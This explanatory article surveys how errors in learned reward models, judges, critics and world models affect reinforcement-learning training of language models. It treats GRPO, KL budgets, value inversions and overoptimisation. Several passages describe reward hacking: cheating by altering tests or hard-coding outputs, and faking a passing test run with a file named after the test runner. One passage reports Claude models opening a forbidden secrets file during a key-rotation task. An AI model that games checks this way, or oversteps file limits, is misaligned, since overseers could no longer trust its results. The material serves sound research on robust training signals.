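# Bounding the influence of learned critics, judges and world models in reinforcement learning

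## The learned parts of a reinforcement-learning system and the feedback behind them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. Engineers have long used it for game-playing programs and robots, and since 2022 it has been a standard part of training large language models. The score may come from the task itself, as when a program passes or fails its tests, but other trained models often supply part of the signal. They estimate how good a behaviour is, how much reward is still to come, or what the environment would have done next. Every such model is wrong on some inputs, and a system that trains against it tends to drift towards those inputs. How much harm this does depends on where in training the model is used.

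The basic picture, as Murphy (2025) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a loop. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The *policy*, which is the system under training, observes the state and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a *reward*, a single number, measures the value of what just happened. One run through the loop is a *rollout*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards from the current step onwards:

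$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the third step is multiplied by 0.81. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is usually zero until the answer is complete. Developers nearly always set γ to 1 for language models, so the reward for an answer isn't discounted for the answer's length.

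*Grounded feedback* is a signal from the real task, such as a test run, a measured outcome or a fresh human label. A *learned component* is a trained model that predicts part of the training signal instead. A *reward model* learns from labels or comparisons to score behaviour. A *judge* is a language model that grades another model's output, often against a written rubric. A *critic*, also called a value function, predicts the future reward expected from a state or a half-finished answer. A *world model* is a learned simulator. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it narrowly as a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward predictor. A *proxy reward* is a learned score that training maximises in place of the true objective.

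### One training step of a coding agent

Suppose a software project has an open bug report about its date parser, which crashes on 29 February. A coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, has to write a patch. The trainer starts many attempts, called rollouts, on the same issue, each in its own copy of the repository. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one family of language models, describes a typical batch of 16 issues with 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per step.

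In each rollout the agent opens the parser, writes a script that reproduces the crash, runs it, reads the error and edits the code. A real computer produces all the error messages, but a world model could predict them instead. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced code execution with a language model that predicts what a command would print and whether it would succeed. An ordinary file system still handled reading and editing.

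After the agent submits its patch, the unit tests are run. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Some hidden tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch; in this example, one of them would parse 29 February. Others already pass and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

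A reward model or judge would enter at the same point, with more or less power. Sun and colleagues used a learned model alone to decide the verdict. The model writes a predicted test report and then a 0 or a 1. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) supplemented the tests with a learned score between 0 and 1. In the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the judge for the coding agent checked only patches that had already passed. It looked for cheating, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs, and could only change a pass to a fail.

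Last, the trainer uses the rewards to update the policy. If the system had a critic, the trainer would use it at this step. The critic might estimate, after each edit, the chance that the final patch will pass. The update could then credit the edit that raised that chance instead of spreading credit over the whole rollout.

Developers accept the errors of learned critics, judges and world models because real feedback is slow, expensive, flawed or missing. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. Sun and colleagues point out that many repositories do not build reliably in a container, and that many academic groups cannot store and distribute thousands of container images. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too specific or unrelated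 to the issue, and that pass-or-fail results cannot rank two failing patches. Creative writing has no exact checker, and human graders disagree.

Reinforcement learning has produced modest gains so far. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked programming issues, Sun and colleagues raised one model's score from 6.2% to 52.0% by training it to imitate recorded solutions, then to 55.0% by reinforcement learning inside the learned environment. Shum and colleagues gained 3 points over training on test results alone. Both relied indirectly on grounded feedback. Sun's models learned from records of agents working in real containers, and Shum's reward model learned from rollouts labelled by real tests.

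### From rewards to an update

Most language-model training uses a *policy gradient*. In words: make each action more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out, and less likely if it turned out worse. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters and *J* is its expected return. *Q* is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V* is the expected return from *s* averaged over the actions the policy might take there. The *advantage*, *A* = *Q* − *V*, measures how much better than expected action *a* is.

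Subtracting *V* does not change the average update. The probabilities of all actions must sum to one, so adding the same constant to every action's score pushes them up and down by amounts that cancel. Bay and Yearick (2026) write in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces its noise. A critic used only as a baseline can therefore be badly wrong and do little more than slow training. *Bootstrapping* is riskier because the trainer uses the critic's prediction in place of rewards it has not yet observed, so the critic's errors affect the direction of the update.

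Critics are also expensive, since a critic for a language model is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to do without one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and, in the original form, divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

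Every token in answer *i* receives this advantage. "Expected" now means the average reward of the policy's other attempts at the same problem, which is measured rather than predicted.

Suppose eight attempts at the date-parser bug each receive a pass-or-fail reward. Bay and Yearick prove that the resulting update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones and is scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, the update is scaled by the standard deviation squared. The numbers below follow from Bay and Yearick's formulas.

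| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Multiplier, original GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, and such groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that they make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. Larger groups help with hard problems because they are less likely to contain only failures. If the agent fixes a bug 5% of the time, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.66 with eight attempts and 0.04 with 64.

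Dividing by the standard deviation has drawn criticism because it gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. With the division, a bug with one success in eight attempts moves the policy 66% as strongly as a bug with four; without it, the figure is 44%. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and also fixes a second fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the original formula averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so the penalty per token shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer. Whether the extra weight on hard problems is a defect depends on the developer's goal. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, the original rule improved results on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that discarding unanimous groups biases the estimated advantage, and that dividing by the standard deviation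 rescales that bias without removing it.

GRPO removes the critic but does not specify where the score comes from. It can come from a learned reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or from tests, as in the coding example.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train against a learned score usually add a penalty for moving far from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability the trained policy gives its own answers and the probability the reference gives them. The KL-regularised objective is then

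$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference writes a certain answer one time in eight and the trained policy writes it always, the divergence is ln 8, about 2.1 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). For an answer the reference would write one time in a million, it is 13.8 nats. A *KL budget* is a limit on this distance, which the coefficient β sets indirectly.

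The penalty discourages strange answers but doesn't forbid them. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula above subtracts about 0.55 units of reward for the one-in-a-million answer. If the reward model overrates that answer by more than 0.55, the error outweighs the penalty. (GRPO applies the term token by token, so the figure is only an illustration.) An iterative version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* also resets the reference to the current policy at the start of every round, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves overall.

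Some recipes omit the KL term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration. Its only reward is answer correctness, so there is less error from learned components to guard against. Training reports also give a different KL figure, which compares the copy of the policy that generates rollouts with the copy being trained. Its median in the *Beam Model Technical Report* was 0.00022 nats per token. This figure reflects stale rollouts and numerical mismatch, and does not measure distance from a reference policy.

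### Why accuracy on past data is not enough

A developer normally checks a reward model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. But the policy's outputs move away from such examples during reinforcement learning, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The highest scores may go to kinds of output that barely appear in the reward model's training data.

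A reward model can have a low average error and still lead a policy to earn no true reward. Suppose one answer in a thousand in the training data has some rare style, and that all such answers deserve a score of 0 but the reward model gives them 1. It scores all other answers correctly, and none of them above 0.9. Its average error is 0.001, which would pass any ordinary validation. A policy that maximises the score will write in the rare style every time and earn a true reward of 0.

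*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch, where *regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Lukas Fluri's summary post of the same name gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers but has hardly ever seen one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The paper proves that regret stays low if the reward model's average error is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest state–action pair in the training data, which is practically zero for a language model. Regularisation towards a reference policy does not remove the problem if the worst behaviour is rare enough in the data.

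These worst-case results establish that a bad reward model can fit the data well, but not how often training finds one. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. In practice, Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models for coding agents that were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished patches, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, one supported steady improvement and the other led to collapse. The patch-selection test had not revealed that the failing model was worse at separating good rollouts from bad across the whole range, or that its scores matched actual success rates only about a third as well as the other model's.

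*Exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well through a component's errors. Researchers have documented it with reward models, judges and simulators. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes engineers revising the judge's rubric during the run as the policy learned new ways to cheat. Grounded checks are also vulnerable, since test suites have gaps too. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

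### Three kinds of authority

The effect of an error in a learned component depends on the component's role in training. If a component that supplies the reward, and so *sets the goal*, is wrong, the policy learns the wrong task, and further training makes it better at that task. Errors in a component that only *speeds up learning* towards a goal set elsewhere, such as a baseline critic, mostly waste computation. A world model *supplies the experience*, so when it is wrong, the policy trains on unrealistic simulated events and may become skilled at a task that exists only in the simulator, even if the goal is correct.

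A learned component's influence depends on its role, not on the type of model. A critic does more than speed up learning once the trainer bootstraps from it. The judge in the *Beam Model Technical Report* helps set the goal, but it can only wrongly reject a good patch; it cannot make a failing patch earn a reward, even if the policy fools it. Sun and colleagues used learned models to supply both the results of running code and the final verdict, so no real tests ran inside the training loop. Learning can also be sped up without a learned component. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores the repository to an earlier point in a rollout, executes alternative actions there, and uses the outcomes to credit individual steps. On SWE-bench Verified, this beat ordinary GRPO by 5.0 points for the same training time.

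The influence of a learned score is easiest to misjudge when it is mixed with other rewards. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), advises against weighted sums in which a learned score can offset a failed test run. Giving the learned score a small weight is not a safe compromise under the original GRPO rule, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose the reward is the test result plus one hundredth of a learned score, and all eight patches for a bug fail. The rewards then differ only through the learned score, and the division scales those small differences up to the same spread that differences in test results would have. On every such bug, the learned score alone determines which patches are reinforced, whatever weight the developer gave it.

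## Deciding which signals must come from the environment

Taking every reward from the real task would guard against errors in learned components, but few developers have time for it. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, calculate that a million one-hour checks, run one after another, would take about 114 years. A thousand machines in parallel would still need six weeks. A million is a low estimate of how many checks reinforcement learning has needed so far, in domains such as board games where each check takes less than a second. Checking a chemical synthesis can take weeks.

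Developers therefore have to choose where to use real feedback. Three theoretical arguments, about bias, rankings and the information in labels, suggest that learned components cannot replace it.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

A noisy reward errs in a different direction each time, while a biased reward keeps erring in the same direction. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out what each does to a policy-gradient update. If the noise averages zero and does not depend on what the policy does, the expected update is exactly right, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. For a biased reward, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

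$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde g-g\rVert^2\big]=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Var}\big[\tilde g^{(1)}\big]+\lVert\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the true gradient, *g̃* is the average of estimates from *K* rollouts, *g̃*⁽¹⁾ is the estimate from a single rollout, and *B* is the total bias that the policy collects on an average rollout. More rollouts shrink the first term but not the second.

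The second term depends on *B* only through its gradient, so a reward model that adds 0.3 to every answer's score does no damage. It does damage when it overrates some answers more than others.

Suppose honest answers are worth 0.7 and flawed ones 0.5, but the reward model overrates only the flawed ones, by 0.3, so they score 0.8 on average. Each score also includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we compare one answer of each kind, the flawed one scores higher 53% of the time. If we compare the average scores of 100 of each, the flawed answers have the higher average about 76% of the time, and with 10,000 of each they almost always do. If the reward model were noisy but unbiased, the honest answers would have the higher average 92% of the time with 100 of each.

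Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested the same distinction on a language model. They took one set of answers to maths problems and computed the update that correct labels would produce. Then they flipped some of the labels, recomputed the update, and measured the cosine between the two updates, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. They flipped labels at random in one condition and flipped roughly the same share by a rule in the other, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

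| Share of labels flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 are due to sampling error. Randomly flipped labels push the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out across a large batch, while correct labels push in a shared direction and add up. Flipping a fraction ε of labels at random multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% reduces it to 40% of its original size without changing its direction. When labels are instead flipped based on answer length, the errors all favour short answers, and flipping 30% turns the update against the true goal.

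The bias argument therefore applies to errors that go in the same direction across many tasks, whether or not a learned component makes them. In the same experiment, an off-the-shelf reward model had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct update, a small but measurable shortfall. That is a good result, but Wilson and colleagues measured it before any training, when the policy's answers were still ordinary. Real tests can also be biased. For example, a test suite that never tries 29 February overrates every patch that ignores leap years, however many times the trainer runs it.

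### Every imperfect ranking is wrong somewhere

Training only needs a reward to rank policies correctly, so a crude proxy can be safe if it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such proxies are rare. It starts with the example of a cleaning robot and three rooms that the owner values at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together, while the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom, and 0 to the kitchen, is safe because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

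That safety disappears once the robot can randomize its actions. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, the proxy reward and the owner's reward are both 0.5. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, the proxy reward falls to 0.4 but the owner's reward rises to 1.4.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls this kind of disagreement a *value inversion*. Two measures of expected return, *J*₁ and *J*₂, have a value inversion on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

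$$J_1(\pi)>J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi')>J_2(\pi)$$

The two measures may use different rewards in one environment, such as the true reward and a reward model, or the same reward in two environments, such as the real one and a world model. Theorem 1 of the paper covers both cases. If neither measure is constant and they do not rank all policies identically, they have a value inversion on any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Skalse and colleagues had proved this for rewards. Extending it to world models needed a new proof because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the environment's transition probabilities.

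The proof compares the directions in which the two measures rise fastest at each policy. If the directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one measure and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form an inversion. If the directions agree everywhere, the two measures must rank all policies identically. Considering only good policies does not rule out inversions, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

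The theorem proves that inversions exist but not that they do harm, since an inversion may involve two policies whose returns differ by only a millionth. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a relaxed definition that ignores inversions below a chosen size, and derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out larger ones. Training also follows a single path through the space of policies and may never reach a serious inversion. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that their definition includes behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training against the proxy is unlikely to find.

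Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prefer a definition closer to what developers fear. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A proxy can contain many inversions without being hackable under this definition.

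Strictly, the theorem does not cover large neural networks. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so the set of policies it can represent cannot contain an open subset. But the geometric idea still applies. If the gradients of the proxy and the true reward with respect to the parameters ever point in different directions, some small parameter change produces an inversion.

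The argument applies whether or not the proxy is learned. An incomplete test suite, for example, is also an imperfect reward and inverts some rankings. The theorem therefore supports limiting optimisation against any proxy, but gives little reason to trust a signal merely because it comes from the environment. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the resulting policy before deployment.

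### When more labels cannot settle the question

A developer who suspects a reward model of bias can collect more labels. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) examines how many would be needed if the labels mislead on some prompts. The argument compares two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on a fraction α of prompts, called hard prompts, where the best action in one world is wrong in the other. On hard prompts, labels favour a given action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Labels on all other prompts carry no information about which world is real.

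Let *L* be the value lost by choosing the policy suited to the wrong world. After *n* labels, the expected loss of any learner, in whichever world is worse for it, is at least

$$\frac{L}{4}\,e^{-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{atanh}(2\varepsilon)\approx 8\varepsilon^2$$

If 1% of prompts are hard and labels on them split 55 to 45, pushing the loss below 1% of *L* takes at least 16,000 labels. Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags hard prompts. By the paper's formula, about 920 labels on flagged prompts are enough, but the developer still has to search about 92,000 prompts to find enough flagged ones.

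These numbers are large but not prohibitive. The guaranteed loss shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(αε²) and grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

Gaikwad's label rule, as worded, leads to a harsher conclusion. Labels favour *the truly better action* with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but the better action is also reversed between the worlds. The two reversals cancel, so the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, and no number of them can tell the worlds apart. Gaikwad's proof assumes that the labels differ, which is the easier case.

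The harsher one is easy to imagine in practice. Suppose a patch has a bug that appears only on 29 February, and 80% of human reviewers approve it, the same share that would approve a correct patch. A thousand more reviews would not reveal whether the developer has the buggy patch, but running it once with that date might. A reward model trained on the reviews would not learn to tell the two patches apart either. This is the strongest of the three arguments for feedback from the environment, but it also shows that fresh human labels may not be enough. The developer needs evidence whose errors differ from those of the labels, and must collect it on the cases where the labels mislead.

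### Reward errors that do no harm, or even help

All three arguments assume that reward errors are harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as harmful, benign or beneficial, and shows that under policy gradient an error's effect depends on which answers it misscores and how often the policy generates those answers.

A harmful error gives a bad answer a high score, or a middling score that is still high enough to draw the policy away from better answers. Misjudging a poor answer is benign if its score stays below the policy's current average, because training still makes that answer less likely. Misjudging an answer that the policy almost never writes is also benign. This second result partly answers the worry about value inversions, because errors on very rare behaviour barely affect a training run of limited length. However, the protection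 weakens as training continues, because in the bound that Shang and colleagues prove, the probability below which an answer counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with training time.

The beneficial error is to underrate a mediocre answer. In the simplest setting they analyse, each answer has a score inside the policy, called a logit, that determines its probability. The logit grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage:

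$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

Suppose the best answer earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%. The average reward is −0.44, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24. Each answer's logit grows in proportion to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's logit grows about 26 times as fast. Once the policy mostly gives the mediocre answer, its updates become small and it rarely samples the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay.

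The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. A similar effect appeared when a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could leave the model following only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. For other pairs of instructions, half credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

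These results cast more doubt on accuracy as a measure of a reward model than on the need for real feedback. Shang and colleagues trained language models against 13 reward models and checked whether each reward model's accuracy predicted how much the language model improved, using another reward model as the true reward. Even after they stopped penalising errors that were probably harmless, the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer cannot tell a helpful error from a harmful one without knowing the true reward and the policy's current behaviour. The surest way to choose a reward model is to train a policy against each candidate and measure the result on the real task.

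### What stood behind the successes

Some systems have improved with no grounded feedback in the training loop. In *majority voting*, the trainer samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one, without an answer key. Wilson and colleagues cite one such method, TTRL, which raised a maths model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%, using the most common of 64 answers. They found that wrong votes tend to be wrong for reasons specific to each problem, so the errors cancel as random errors would, which helps to explain the gain. On all five models they tested, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from an answer key, within measurement error.

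Training with the answer key still gave better results. After 20 steps on another small model, voting had raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points and the key had raised it by 26. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with the key. Voting mainly made the model more consistent, while training with the key also corrected some of the model's consistent errors.

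Voting works less well in longer runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that it helped only a model already specialised in mathematics. Other models either failed or improved for a while and then collapsed, in one case after 500 steps, towards a single output that guaranteed agreement. The specialised model had learned from a large body of mathematical text before reinforcement learning began, and that knowledge probably grounded its votes.

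*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the collapse to the parameters that problems share. Because of this sharing, a slight tilt that affects all the problems can reinforce itself until the model gives the same answer to everything. The collapse appears only when training uses many problems, and in Ding's theory a model that starts out confident escapes it. Ding and Wilson and colleagues both trace the damage to errors that share a direction, although their results seem to conflict because Wilson and colleagues found that large and varied batches cancel errors. Wilson and colleagues studied short runs, and they detected a small shared component already building up between steps. In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse entirely by removing the shared direction.

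A shared direction is almost guaranteed when a model grades itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that uses the same parameters as policy and verifier. Its reward can rise because the answers improve or because the verifier grows lenient, and nothing in training favours better answers over leniency. Without safeguards, the verifier drifted towards approving everything, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

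World models have a better record, and it is easier to see what real data they relied on. Timor and colleagues point to the Dreamer agents and MuZero, which used learned models to learn to play games and control simulated bodies. Dreamer 3 updates its policy entirely on imagined rollouts, but its world model learns from actual play, which Rozanov and colleagues put at about 100 million game steps. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded experience, and MuZero learned from games it actually played. The simulated coding environment of Sun and colleagues also relied on real runs.

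All of these learned signals depend on earlier grounded feedback. A system therefore needs grounded feedback at some point in its history, but a learned signal can replace it in any single training step as long as the signal's errors are scattered across tasks and the policy stays close to the data the signal was learned from. Grounded feedback is hardest to replace where a component decides which finished work counts as good, and where its mistakes are likely to repeat.

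### What counts as grounded

A signal can be untrustworthy even if a real computer produced it. One practical way to vet a reward is to trace it back to the event it is supposed to measure and ask, at each step, whether the policy could have produced the same record without doing the work. An agent's report that all tests passed is not enough, because the agent wrote it, and a transcript of the session is partly the agent's own account. In a typical Python project, an agent can fake the output of a test run by adding a file named after the test runner that prints a passing summary. It also helps to ask whether anyone has tried to cheat the signal, and whether the signal would miss the same mistakes as the learned component it is meant to correct.

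*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) builds coding and operations tasks around the first two questions. The agent can act only through recorded channels. A separate process, which the agent cannot reach, cryptographically signs every command, every network request and every opening of a forbidden file. After the episode, a verifier with no network access computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task's services. The verifier ignores the transcript and judges actions by their effects, so rewording a command without changing its effects does not change the reward. Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs honest solutions, which must score 1, and scripted cheats, which must score 0. The first release has 40 distinct cheats.

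In one task, the agent had to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened that file in 11 of 24 attempts, typically because they searched the whole project for leftover copies of the old key and the search opened every file. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. When Ghosh restated the rule at that step and specified that searching a file counted as opening it, the models opened the file in 0 of 24 attempts. Most of the change came from Haiku, the smallest model, which went from 7 of 8 attempts to none.

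The signatures guarantee that the record is authentic, but not that the grader checks for the right things. One scripted cheat initially earned full marks by writing the new key backwards into a script, and Ghosh had to extend the grader to catch it. Ghosh acknowledges that in another task a patch can still pass by treating one known test case as a special exception. Ghosh measured existing models but did not train any against these graders, and warns that a policy trained that way may find more holes. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, licenses further tasks commercially, so a training run by an independent group would be more convincing evidence.

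## Setting how hard to optimise against a reward model

A developer who trains a policy against a reward model has to decide how far the policy may move from its starting point. Moving further lets the policy use more of what the reward model has learned about good answers, but moving too far lets it exploit the reward model's errors. The right distance depends on how many labels the reward model was trained on and how its errors are distributed. The available methods for limiting this distance also fail in different ways.

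### The gold-model experiments

Collecting human ratings at every stage of many training runs costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Then they optimised against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

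They tried two ways of optimising. *Best-of-n* sampling draws *n* answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 nats for 60,000. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

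$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and larger reward models have a smaller β. In both formulas, the gain rises to a peak and then falls. It returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-*n*, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

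Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward, however high the score goes.

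Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. The penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. In their runs, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL budget tuned for one method does not carry over to the other.

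### How much optimisation the labels can support

More labels gave higher gold scores in these experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a fixed universe of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. Before the prompt is known, annotators compare *M* pairs of answers. The reference policy picks a relevant answer without knowing its reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the labels, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy must not exceed *K*. Its gain over μ, written Δ, then satisfies

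$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data. The budget half uses a standard inequality: for any function *f*, the average of *f* under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of *e^f* under the second. Let the first distribution come from the trained policy and the second from the reference policy, and let *f* be *t*(*R* − μ), where *R* is the reward of the chosen answer and *t* is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so the logarithm is at most *t*²σ²/2. Dividing by *t* gives

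$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

For the data half, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and on average at most 2*pM* of these are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. The policy therefore can do no better than pick the best relevant labelled answer. The expected maximum of *N* normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log *N*), and extending this calculation to a random number of relevant answers gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

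Suppose *p* is 0.01, so that one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons | Relevant labelled answers | Data term | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 600 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7σ |

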